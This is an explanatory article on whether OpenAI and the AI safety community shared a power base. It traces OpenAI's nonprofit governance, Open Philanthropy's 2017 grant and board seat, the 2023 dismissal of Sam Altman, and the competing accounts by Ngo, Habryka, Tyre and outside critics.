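# Did OpenAI and the AI safety community share a power base? The argument, the evidence and the 2023 dismissal of Sam Altman

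## What were OpenAI and the AI safety community?

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory whose founders feared what advanced AI might do in the wrong hands, and a nonprofit still controls it. The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, funders and organisations whose main concern is catastrophic risk from advanced AI, including human extinction. People have moved between the two for most of OpenAI's history. People disagree about whether the two also shared a power base, meaning the people, money, institutions and reputation that a group can draw on to get its way. Much of the disagreement concerns November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days.

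### The AI safety community

The community's oldest organisation is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, co-founded it in 2000 under another name. He at first hoped to bring about superhuman AI quickly, but within a few years he decided that such a machine would probably be disastrous unless someone first worked out how to give it the right goals, and the institute turned to that problem. In 2009 he started LessWrong, a web forum about clear reasoning, where many readers came to share his worries about AI and where much of the community's debate still takes place.

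Most of the AI safety community's money came through effective altruism (EA), a movement to do the most good with given resources. EA grew up around 2010, partly among philosophers at Oxford, and at first favoured causes such as malaria nets. Many of its members later came to think that extra money would do more good if spent on preventing human extinction, and they gave AI a higher priority. The largest EA-linked funder was Open Philanthropy, which spent the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, and which was renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. In *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board*, published in Understanding AI three days after the dismissal, the journalist Timothy B. Lee reported that Open Philanthropy had given $55 million to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University,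 and had also funded a group that paid the salaries of AI policy staff in Congress. Open Philanthropy also made a large grant to OpenAI in 2017.

Universities gave the AI safety community some of the standing that a web forum could not. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published the book *Superintelligence* in 2014, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, has run a research centre on the problem at Berkeley since 2016. The community also included safety teams inside the companies that build AI. The blogger Scott Alexander pointed out in *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, on Astral Codex Ten, that two of the biggest safety teams were at OpenAI and at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which were also the two biggest AI developers.

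The parts overlap a good deal. Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, then founded the Alignment Research Center, an independent nonprofit, and later worked on testing AI models for the US government. A reader of LessWrong might well take an Open Philanthropy grant, do a doctorate at Berkeley and join a company's safety team without feeling that they had changed sides.

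They also disagree, most persistently about that last step. Alexander set out both positions. People on the companies' safety teams may reasonably think that building AI and making it safe go together, just as the people who build aeroplanes also keep them from crashing. But many in the community believe that AI could end the world, that nobody yet knows how to prevent this, and that the best hope is delay. They see working at OpenAI much as someone worried about the climate would see working at an oil company, and Alexander asked whether the community should be as hostile to AI companies as environmental activists are to oil firms.

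Richard Ngo was working at OpenAI when he described the AI safety community in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (Ngo, 2024). He wrote that its members are more inclined than most other advocacy groups to judge actions by their results, feel more urgency and personal responsibility, and focus more on like-minded elites. He attributed the focus on elites partly to how new the community is, since the environmental movement is much older, and partly to how abstract the risks are. These are one member's impressions, unsupported by figures, though Ngo was well placed to form them.

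The community's boundary is harder to settle. In 2023 Altman and senior colleagues signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. If signing was enough for membership, OpenAI's chief executive belonged to the community that some people blame for his dismissal. When OpenAI proposed to end nonprofit control, Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues (2025), in the open letter *Not for Private Gain*, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop it. Russell and several former OpenAI employees signed the letter, but so did the economist Joseph Stiglitz and a Catholic social justice lobby, and nobody would describe all the signatories as AI safety people. The definition above, which is based on a person's main concern, includes Christiano and excludes Altman. It does not clearly place others, including Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's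 chief scientist until 2024, who came to the subject as a builder of AI and grew more worried as his systems improved.

### Alignment research and capabilities research

The quarrel about working for AI companies depends on a distinction between alignment research and capabilities research. Alignment research is meant to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, while capabilities research makes the systems able to do more. OpenAI made much the same distinction in 2019, when it divided its staff of about 100 into capabilities, safety and policy.

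The same work can be both safety and capabilities research. A method that makes a model follow its user's wishes more faithfully also makes it more useful, because it can do more of what people want. Safety research can also depend on capabilities research, since studying how powerful systems go wrong often requires someone to build one first.

### A nonprofit to get there before Google

In May 2015 Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, sent Elon Musk an email that later became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Altman suggested a sort of Manhattan Project whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit,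 with start-up-style pay for its staff.

The result was OpenAI, announced on 11 December 2015 (OpenAI, 2015). Altman and Musk were co-chairs, Sutskever was research director, and Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, was chief technology officer. The stated goal was to advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Researchers would publish their work, and OpenAI would share any patents with the world. Backers including Musk, Altman, Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud business committed $1 billion between them, but Hedley and colleagues put the donations that OpenAI raised as a nonprofit at only $130.5 million.

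The founders also promised to spread AI widely, though the wording of that promise has changed. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reprinted the press release the day it came out for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks. In that version, AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The copy on OpenAI's website now reads "as possible", without "safely". Even the cautious version did not satisfy Bostrom, a leading figure in the safety community whose book, by Lee's account, had inspired Musk's and Altman's fears. He told *Wired* in 2016 that if a button could do bad things to the world, you would not want to give it to everyone.

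*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) quotes an early proposal from Altman to Musk that five people, including the two of them, decide what was good for the world whenever that was not obvious. According to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, tax filings for 2016 list three directors on the first board: Altman, Musk and Chris Clark, an OpenAI employee. Under bylaws dating from that January, a majority of the directors could add or remove board members. Altman said at the time that he had "very little" experience with nonprofits.

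In 2018 OpenAI set out its principles in a charter. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest. OpenAI also promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. But it held that it had to be at the cutting edge of capabilities, because policy work and safety advocacy "alone would be insufficient". People who accepted that reasoning could regard capabilities work at OpenAI as safety work, while those who rejected it had grounds to see OpenAI as one more competitor in a dangerous race.

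### How a charity came to control a company

By 2019, OpenAI's leaders expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff to stay at the cutting edge, more than they thought donors would give. An ordinary company could have sold shares, but its directors would then have had to answer to shareholders. In March, OpenAI (2019) announced a compromise that it called a "capped-profit" company.

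The new business, OpenAI LP, was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners hold a financial stake but have little control. The limited partners were the investors and employees. The general partner was a company that the nonprofit wholly owned, so the nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI LP. Investors' returns were capped, at 100 times their investment for the first round. Someone who invested $10 million in that round could therefore receive at most $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

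Other rules limited directors' conflicts of interest. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at a time, and only those without one could vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Investors and employees signed documents accepting that the charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. A large purple box on the first page contained this warning. OpenAI later advised investors to think of their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and had committed about $13 billion by 2023, but still had no seat on the board.

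### The power to dismiss

The board's power over the chief executive came from ordinary company law. In Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, a board can generally appoint and remove a company's officers as it sees fit, as lawyers explained to start-up founders on JD Supra after the dismissal. Shareholders in a normal company can vote out directors whose decisions they dislike. But OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders, and only the directors could elect or remove a director, according to Reuters' *Few ways to force OpenAI governance changes* (2023). This kind of board, known as a self-perpetuating board, is common among charities, but it is much less common for one to control a business worth tens of billions of dollars.

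OpenAI's directors owed their duty to the mission. In *Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate*, from May 2023, Altman listed nonprofit control among the provisions that kept OpenAI focused on its long-term mission. He said that each director had to act in furtherance of "safe AGI that is broadly beneficial", and that the principal beneficiary was humanity, not OpenAI's investors. A director who believed that the chief executive was endangering the mission could therefore vote to remove him even if investors lost a lot of money. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit law, said at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit that when a charity's board finds that a chief executive is not advancing the mission, it is appropriate to discharge that person. Musk's side had called Schizer, as Piedmont Exedra reported, but on this point he was describing a standard duty of charity boards.

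Humanity cannot sue to enforce the directors' duty. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could enforce it on the public's behalf, though one specialist told Reuters that enforcement against nonprofits is widely thought to be weak. In practice, the decision lay with the board members. Departures had shrunk the board to six by the autumn of 2023, so four votes were enough to remove the chief executive. The six were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

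OpenAI's board had legal control and owed investors nothing in law, but it depended on them for the money and computing power that kept the laboratory going. Confino (2023), in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, noted that investors without a vote could withhold future funding, where their contracts allowed it, and that Microsoft could withhold the computers on which OpenAI's models ran. The staff could also leave.

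### Timeline

- **11 December 2015:** Altman, Musk and others announce OpenAI as a nonprofit.
- **2017:** Open Philanthropy makes its grant to OpenAI, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joins the board.
- **February 2018:** Musk leaves the board after failing to win control of OpenAI.
- **11 March 2019:** OpenAI announces its capped-profit company under the nonprofit's control.
- **2021:** Former OpenAI researchers found Anthropic, a rival company.
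- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **17 November 2023:** The board dismisses Altman, as OpenAI (2023) announced that day; within five days he is on his way back.
- **July 2024:** Ngo's post on LessWrong sets off an argument about the safety community and power.
- **28 October 2025:** The nonprofit becomes the OpenAI Foundation and keeps control of the company, with a 26% stake, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.
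- **12 May 2026:** Altman testifies against Musk's charge that he "stole a charity", as reported by Ruwitch (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*.
- **September 2026:** The OpenAI Foundation appoints Christiano to its board.

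## What does it mean to share a power base, and who says these two did?

Ngo's July 2024 post, *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, was about the AI safety community's habit of gathering power, and barely mentioned OpenAI except as Ngo's employer. In the LessWrong comments, Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that operates the site, cited OpenAI as an obvious example of a group outside the safety community's power base. Ngo seems to have doubted this, and gave five reasons to think that OpenAI and safety people had for a time been building power together.

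Two other accounts compete with theirs. One is that OpenAI and the safety community struck a bargain, and that OpenAI gained much more from it. The other, popular with people outside both groups, is that the two are a single bloc.

### Structural power-seeking

Ngo called the safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it "tends to take actions which significantly increase its power". This definition is about a group's actions, not its motives. His examples were raising a lot of money, gaining influence in governments and companies, trying to control how AI systems get their values, favouring job and grant applicants who worry about AI risk, keeping research and models unpublished, and recruiting students. Ngo wrote that a group might do all of this for good reasons, and that nobody gets anything done without doing some of it.

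Outsiders cannot check why someone wants power, because a person who wants it for its own sake and a person who wants it to prevent a catastrophe will both seek money and influence with regulators. Onlookers therefore tend to ignore the stated motive and ask who would end up with more power. Ngo thought this a useful habit because people so often make arguments that suit their own interests. He used it to explain hostility to the safety community, from attacks on billionaire philanthropy to the rise of a movement for open-source AI. He expected struggles over AI to get harder as more people realised that control over it was worth having, because some of the newcomers would be extremely good at winning them. He advised working on legitimacy, for example by informing the public, and caring more about whether decision-makers were competent than about whether they already feared AI.

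Several readers objected. One, posting as Akash, complained that Ngo had not mentioned his job at OpenAI, since the company probably benefits if the safety community has little influence. Ngo added a disclosure. Another doubted that the safety community sought power any harder than the Sierra Club or the Club of Rome, and Ngo conceded that movements are hard to compare. Will Aldred, on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested that safety people could instead get better at winning power struggles. A later reviewer of *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* scored it zero, arguing that AI safety would become a partisan issue in America as soon as voters cared about it, however tactfully its advocates behaved.

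Ngo and Habryka also disagreed about what counts as seeking power. Ngo included most proposals for AI safety regulation, because they would let safety people decide which models to allow. Habryka argued elsewhere in the comments that someone who asks the US government to act against dangerous AI gains almost no power, since the government would be the one acting. Ngo's position seems stronger where the rules require expert evaluators and most of them come from the safety community. Habryka's fits a plain ban better, since a ban leaves experts less to decide.

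Two groups can both be structurally power-seeking without sharing a power base, as when two political parties each try to keep the other out of office. Showing that OpenAI and the safety community shared one requires evidence that each could draw on the other's people, money, institutions or reputation.

### The exchange between Ngo and Habryka

The argument began over who the label "AI safety community" covered. One commenter doubted that people interested in AI safety were a community at all and thought Ngo's description fitted only the alignment researchers of the San Francisco Bay Area. Habryka wanted to divide that group further, arguing that Lightcone and MIRI shared no meaningful power base with most of the EA-aligned researchers in Berkeley, and that Lightcone could not even receive money from Open Philanthropy.

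Ngo answered with a comparison from religion. An Episcopalian tells a Muslim neighbour that his church has no real power base in common with the town's Baptists, because the two congregations argue about theology and the Baptists' main funder gives the Episcopalians nothing. Yet the congregations mix socially, spend time at each other's churches, have similar motives and campaign for many of the same policies. Ngo did not think the neighbour would find the claim credible. He thought people tend to overrate differences that seem large to members but can look trivial to outsiders. In his view, a power base normally consists of "several broadly-aligned and somewhat-overlapping factions", each seeking power for itself. People usefully speak of the US government as one power base although Republicans and Democrats are bitterly opposed, and of "big tech" although its companies compete fiercely.

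Another commenter, who knew more about churches, challenged the analogy. Conservative Anglicans and conservative Baptists mostly agree on policy, but they worship differently, get their money from different members and are organised in nearly opposite ways, since Anglicans have a hierarchy and each Baptist congregation governs itself. The commenter was inclined to call them separate power bases within a wider conservative Christian world. If that is right, agreement on policy is weak evidence of a shared power base, and dependence on the same money and people is stronger evidence.

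Habryka conceded that "a shared power base" would have been the better description a few years earlier, but thought that much had changed since the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of EA's largest donors. Habryka was talking about the factions within AI safety, such as Lightcone, MIRI and Open Philanthropy, not about OpenAI.

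He conceded nothing about OpenAI, which he brought up as a case where he guessed that he and Ngo agreed. He wrote that several effective altruists had sat on OpenAI's board, but that even then "they didn't have much influence on OpenAI". He thought it had always made the most sense to treat the two as separate groups, at least in how they pursued power.

The reply appears to be Ngo's, since Habryka had addressed the remark to him. It began "I'm not totally sure" and listed five things that had been true at one time or another:

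1. OpenAI was the most prominent group talking publicly about AI risk.
2. Altman was the most prominent person talking publicly about large-scale regulation of AI.
3. Safety-minded people did OpenAI's best capabilities work, on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that came before ChatGPT.
4. Safety-minded people worked on things that led to ChatGPT, above all reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer.
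5. Musk tried to take over OpenAI, and a coalition of safety people and the rest of the staff resisted him.

Ngo suggested that, to someone who did not believe in AGI at all, this would look as though OpenAI and AI safety people had to a significant extent been building a shared power base and "just couldn't keep that power base together".

This is a cautious claim, because Ngo was describing how things would look to a sceptical outsider and marked the part about who resisted Musk as a guess. The items on his list vary in strength. OpenAI's talk of AI risk and Altman's talk of regulation are weak evidence, because both could have talked that way as the safety community's allies, customers or rivals. The work on GPT-2, GPT-3 and ChatGPT is better evidence, because it shows safety-minded people adding to OpenAI's power, but it does not show what the safety community could then do with that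 power. A joint defence against Musk would be the strongest evidence, because people who merely work in the same organisation do not usually take sides together in a fight over who controls it.

Safety people might also have had a reason to help build up OpenAI without anyone buying their support. The community had long held that the ideal AGI project would be a careful one with a lead of at least a year over less cautious competitors. Another LessWrong commenter pointed out that nobody had said how to tell whether a leading project was careful enough to deserve the lead, so people at OpenAI were free to decide that theirs was.

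### Two meanings of "takeover"

The takeover on Ngo's list was Musk's attempt in 2017 and 2018 to lead OpenAI or fold it into Tesla, his car company. It is easy to confuse with Altman's dismissal in November 2023, which some people call a coup. Nobody was trying to acquire OpenAI then, and its directors dismissed Altman using a power they already held.

If safety people and the rest of OpenAI stood together against Musk, they were allies at that time. The 2023 dismissal, which set some of the directors against most of the staff, can only show whether an alliance had lasted until then or had ever been strong. Someone who reads Ngo's list with the dismissal in mind will also get the sides wrong, because he puts safety people and Altman on the same side against Musk.

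Musk does not fit neatly into either camp, because he helped found OpenAI out of a fear of AI that many in the safety community shared. Resistance to him could have been a disagreement about whether one man should control AGI, or simply about who should be in charge, rather than a defense of safety against someone indifferent to it.

### Ngo's two tests

Habryka complained that lumping groups together stops being useful at some point. He wrote that one could count everyone who worries about AI as part of big tech, but that doing so would obscure what mattered most about them. Ngo agreed that the differences were real but wanted a principled way to weigh them, since anyone accused of belonging to a powerful group can find some way in which they differ from it. He proposed asking how fiercely two groups fight each other and how many policies they both support.

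Ngo thought the fighting within AI safety was mild. Habryka had described factions "taking active steps to eradicate the other party", which Ngo called massive hyperbole. Real enemies in the AI debate attack each other in major newspapers and use the law, and he had heard of nothing so harsh inside AI safety. In practice, most of the factions also supported the same things, including AI legislation and efforts to convince policymakers of the risk.

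Habryka's answer surprised several readers. He said he had tried, within what seemed to him reasonable bounds, to get the EA community "to shut down or disappear". After spending about 40% of his time over a year and a half trying to reform it, he had argued for various people to be fired and had urged people inside and outside EA to reconsider their ties to it. One reader wrote that the thread had made them less likely to lump Lightcone in with the rest.

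The quarrel was also partly about money. In *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, a 2025 podcast episode, Habryka claimed that Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that Open Philanthropy could then fund only projects that obviously posed no risk to that reputation. The hosts themselves called the episode "pretty one sided", but it does show a major funder and a major institution of the safety community falling out. Their dispute was over grants and reputation, and it involved none of the lawsuits that Ngo had in mind.

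Ngo devised the tests for factions within AI safety, but they can also be applied to OpenAI. Before November 2023, safety people seldom attacked OpenAI in the press and did not use the law against it. Since then, some have done both. The former employees who signed *Not for Private Gain* asked two attorneys general to block OpenAI's plans, the kind of legal measure that Ngo thought marked real enemies. The first test therefore suggests that the two sides had shared a power base but no longer did by the end of 2023 or soon after, much as Ngo said.

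But people keep quiet for reasons other than friendship. They may want a job, fear losing access, or have accepted something in return, and to outsiders their silence looks like an alliance. The policy test has a similar weakness. A company may favour strict licensing because it fears AI, or because it can afford the paperwork and its smaller competitors cannot. To tell these cases apart, we need to know what each side got from the other and whether the weaker side could ever change the stronger side's decisions.

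### A bargain, or co-optation

In a LessWrong comment after the dismissal, Eli Tyre argued that OpenAI had made a bargain with Open Philanthropy. Someone had given Altman credit for putting effective altruists on OpenAI's board, which turned out to be risky for him. Tyre thought Altman deserved no credit, because OpenAI had received Open Philanthropy's grant and, more importantly in Tyre's view, its endorsement in return for a board seat. He said the endorsement helped OpenAI recruit talented people who cared about safety and headed off what might have been loud criticism from an intellectually influential group.

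The argument depends on the claim that EA could have spread the idea that trying to build AGI was wrong, and that some talented researchers might then have been ashamed to work for OpenAI. Instead, according to Tyre, many effective altruists disapproved of OpenAI in private, mostly said nothing in public, and went to work there. After it released ChatGPT and, in 2023, the GPT-4 model, OpenAI was rich and famous and no longer needed their approval. Tyre suggested that Altman then moved against the people he had traded with. He cited a rumour that Altman's effort to get Toner off the board had set off the dismissal, and observed that Altman ended up with more control than before.

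Sociologists call one version of this co-optation. An organisation takes in possible opponents, perhaps by giving them seats on its board, and they stop being a threat to it. Co-optation differs from an ordinary exchange in what the newcomers can do once they are inside. If Open Philanthropy's seat let it change what OpenAI did, both sides gained from the trade. If the seat only let it watch other people make decisions, OpenAI had neutralised a critic and given up little in return.

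Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, another LessWrong user, objected that Tyre was treating Altman as uniquely Machiavellian. He found this naive and misleading, and thought the community had become too interested in individual people and companies. The dates give his objection some support, since Altman was a co-chair of OpenAI when Open Philanthropy made its grant and did not become chief executive until two years later. One commenter went further than Tyre and imagined that Altman had designed the board as a trap for Musk, whom Altman expected to run the company, and was later caught in it himself. The commenter admitted not having checked whether the dates fit, and added that ordinary motives might be enough to explain what happened.

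Tyre wrote that he was far from the events and had no confidence about the politics. He would bet only at even odds that Altman had been watching EA as a potential threat. Altman has said that he was annoyed at being "the villain of the EAs" until he met their heroes, but he named Karnofsky as one he thought was really great. He may simply have wanted Karnofsky on the board.

Both sides could have made this bargain in good faith, however. A young laboratory wanted money, staff and a reputation for responsibility, while a funder wanted some influence over a technology it considered dangerous. Each could offer what the other lacked. Another commenter suggested that Altman gave the nonprofit its power with the best of intentions, then came to regret it and tried to take it back once the company was doing so well that he seemed to have given away too much. In this version, the safety community's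 mistake was to accept something in return that would lose its value if OpenAI succeeded. The seat came with a vote on the board, but the company got the money, the staff and the fame.

### One bloc, seen from outside

People who think fears about AI are exaggerated often see no point in separating OpenAI from the safety community. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave the best-known version of this view in his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He borrowed from the economist Bruce Yandle, who had noticed that American restrictions on selling alcohol were supported both by Baptists, who believed drink was wicked, and by bootleggers, who made money selling it illegally. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists sincerely believe AI could destroy humanity, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from rules that protect a few approved companies against start-ups and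 open-source software. He expected the bootleggers to get what they wanted and the Baptists to be disappointed. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, so he had his own interest in the outcome.

Baptists serve a different purpose here than in Ngo's analogy, where Ngo used two churches to argue that similar groups can make up one power base. Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers only have to want the same law. They need not have met, and they might well despise each other. Taken strictly, Andreessen's comparison describes two groups with separate resources whose interests happen to coincide. It supports the claim that safety campaigners were useful to OpenAI, but leaves open whether either group could call on the other for help.

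Scott Alexander's 2022 comparison with fossil fuels comes closer to describing a real bloc. He asked readers to imagine that oil companies and environmental campaigners thought of themselves as one "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties. He suggested that AI worked roughly this way. Alexander is sympathetic to the safety community and did not doubt that its fears were sincere. To explain the closeness, he speculated on Astral Codex Ten that DeepMind had hoped to gather the best AI researchers in one place under safety-conscious leaders, who could then take time to check their work instead of racing anyone.

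With that addition, the case for a single bloc does not depend on a conspiracy. Many people at OpenAI and in the safety community believed that someone would build AGI, that it would be immensely powerful, and that careful people should be in charge of it. They read the same writers, and some moved from one group to the other and back. Someone who rejects those beliefs will see their quarrels as a dispute over which careful people should be in charge. Ngo had tried to take this view when he imagined someone who did not believe in AGI at all.

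In 2026 the single-bloc view entered American politics. In the Fortune article *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) reported that the Trump administration had attacked EA for promoting AI "doom", and that critics called this a distraction from growing public concern. A month later, in *INVESTIGATION*, published in the student paper The Stanford Review, Wang (2026) alleged a premeditated effort by Silicon Valley's effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. The alleged network included political action committees, research nonprofits and industry leaders. Wang's article is a good example of the single-bloc claim, but shared money and opinions do not prove that anyone was coordinating the people who had them.

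History counts against the cruder versions of the claim, in which companies invented the danger to advertise their products. *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, written by a co-founder of the research project AI Impacts, gives a timeline of the writer's own involvement in the subject. Before OpenAI existed, the writer was already running an online reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and studying historical cases to find out whether preparing for dangers early is worthwhile. Most people around them then thought the risks from AI were at least a decade away. MIRI's work is older still. The leaders of most big technology companies have also played down the risk of extinction, which would be odd if the idea were an industry sales pitch. But a sincere and independent movement can still merge with an industry later, and the timeline is not evidence against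 that.

### How Ngo's view changed

Ngo has since moved away from his 2024 position, though he still relies on many of the same facts. He later wrote that the OpenAI board affair did more than anything else to shake him out of complacency and make him think about politics.

The first public sign of a change was a talk Ngo gave at an EA conference in Boston, published as *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (Ngo, 2025). He said that EA and AI safety had spent years working out ideas, then years trying to put them into practice, and that they now affected the whole world. At that scale, having a big effect was no longer enough, because the effect might be bad. He cited environmentalism as a warning, maintaining that it had made climate change worse by blocking nuclear power. He could picture AI safety doing comparable harm by greatly speeding up AI or by concentrating control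 over it. He still told the audience that he loved the AI safety community.

By 2026 Ngo had left OpenAI, and his essay *What just happened?* was much harsher. He argued that alignment researchers had played a major part in advancing AI capabilities over the previous decade, and that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research had therefore lost most of its meaning. In 2024 he had listed GPT-2, GPT-3 and RLHF as signs that safety people and OpenAI were building power together. He now cited the same work as evidence that safety people had helped OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic push towards AGI "under the banner of safety".

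Ngo blamed a way of thinking he called "pragmatic alignment", which lets people defend almost any work on AI by imagining a future in which it helps. A researcher might say that safety work needs stronger models to study, that a rival would build the thing anyway, or that it is better to make progress now than to leave room for a sudden jump later. Ngo thought that each argument might be sound in some cases, but that people accepted them very readily when the work brought them money, prestige or a place near the centre of events, and that the community almost never called out those who misused the arguments.

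Ngo's best evidence on that point is his own behavior. When another researcher, Adam Shimi, wrote a LessWrong post about criticism of AI companies, Ngo gave it the strongest downvote the site allowed. He thinks he did this because he was afraid the alignment community would alienate OpenAI; nobody had to pay or threaten him. Ngo's tests from 2024 could easily have missed this, since the absence of fighting would have counted as a sign of a shared base even though fear was part of the reason for it.

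On this account, the companies gained the use of the safety community's people and reputation, whatever the community had hoped to get in return. That is close to Tyre's bargain, but it doesn't require Altman to have outwitted anyone, because the researchers persuaded themselves. It also makes it harder to say who captured whom. Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's work to scale up GPT-3, had been the lead author of a founding paper of practical safety research, and went on to run Anthropic. Anyone who calls this an industry takeover of safety has to explain why a safety researcher led so much of it.

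Ngo concluded in *What just happened?* that the alignment community had forfeited its moral claim to power, however altruistic its reasons for wanting it. He did not think its members were less ethical than other elites, but he held them to a higher standard because they thought more earnestly about their effect on the world than any group of similar size. He made partial exceptions for campaigners who want to pause AI and, "to some extent", for the OpenAI board, citing them as examples of people willing to stand up to the powerful.

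Much of this rests on Ngo's reading of other people's motives, and some of those people disagree with him. Christiano, whose influence on the field Ngo examined at length, has defended his work on RLHF in writing and does not think it mattered much to ChatGPT's success. Ngo had also praised Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and then warned the public about it. A commenter from ACS, a small alignment research group, argued that the public listened to Kokotajlo partly because he had worked at OpenAI, and that a more far-sighted Kokotajlo who refused to join would have had trouble getting noticed. The commenter's own group had kept quiet about ideas that might have sped up AI, and it struggled to find funding and keep its staff. If that is typical, even OpenAI's critics drew some of their standing from OpenAI, a kind of shared reputation that neither Habryka nor Ngo had considered in 2024.

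Others have since taken the argument beyond OpenAI. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argued that EA had grown too close to AI companies to stop AI and too open to handing the future over to it, and wanted humanists to take the lead instead. Wang's article, published three weeks earlier, had accused effective altruists of organising a campaign to slow AI down. Both writers saw close ties between EA and AI companies, so the ties alone don't show which side was using the other.

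### What each view predicts

All four views accept that people moved between OpenAI and the safety community, that Open Philanthropy's grant came with a board seat, and that both groups talked about extinction. They differ about what followed. If the two were separate, little of value should have passed between them beyond ordinary employment. If they shared a base or made a bargain, a lot should have passed. OpenAI's decisions can help distinguish these last two cases. Allies should sometimes have changed what OpenAI did, while people it had merely bought off should have had seats and titles but lost most of the arguments that mattered.

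A crisis is the hardest test of an alliance, because people have to choose whom to support, but it mostly shows the state of the alliance at that moment. An alliance could have existed in 2018 and ended by 2023, so one view may fit the early years and another the later ones. Ngo's 2024 account includes such a change.

| View | Resources | Goals | Say over decisions | Conduct in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
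| **Separate groups** (Habryka, 2024) | Each finds its own money and staff; little passes between them except through ordinary hiring | Similar words about risk, different aims | EA-linked directors rarely change what OpenAI does | Each looks after itself, and neither expects loyalty from the other |
| **A shared base that broke up** (Ngo, 2024) | Money, staff and reputation move both ways, and each gains when the other does | Largely the same at first: careful people should reach AGI first; they drift apart later | Safety people sometimes change what OpenAI builds or releases | They stand together against Musk; later the alliance splits, with safety-minded people on both sides |
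| **A bargain, or co-optation** (Tyre; in part Ngo, 2026) | OpenAI gets money, recruits, approval and silence; safety people get seats, jobs and access | Different from the start, or bent over time towards the company's | Seats and titles, but little effect on the decisions that matter most | The bargain fails once OpenAI no longer needs it, and OpenAI keeps the staff and the money |
| **A single bloc** (outside critics) | The same donors and networks support both | The same in practice: control of AI by a small, approved circle | The same circle guides both the company and the campaigners | Quarrels are about who leads, and both sides still back the same regulation |

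## What did the safety community's money and board seats buy at OpenAI?

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI could spend the money as it liked. Open Philanthropy got no shares, but its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join the board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy explained these terms publicly in *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), which OpenAI's staff reviewed before publication.

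### The terms of the 2017 grant

Open Philanthropy cared more about the partnership than about what the money would pay for. It reasoned that if AI transformed the world within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any group that worked only on reducing risk. It wanted to be close to at least one of the two laboratories that seemed to matter most, OpenAI and DeepMind. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research.

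Open Philanthropy also hoped that a tie to a leading laboratory would raise the "legitimacy" of work on AI risk and improve the careers open to people who wanted to do it. Critics of the grant usually describe OpenAI benefiting from the safety community's reputation, but Open Philanthropy also meant the community to benefit from OpenAI's. That intended mutual benefit makes the grant better evidence for a shared power base than a simple purchase would be.

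Open Philanthropy disclosed other ties to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. She joined OpenAI in 2018, and both siblings became vice-presidents there. One LessWrong commenter compared this to companies hiring their regulators' relatives, but offered no evidence that the promotions were connected to Karnofsky's board seat. Another replied that any attempt at capture was mutual, since a funder worried about safety would also want OpenAI to promote safety-minded people.

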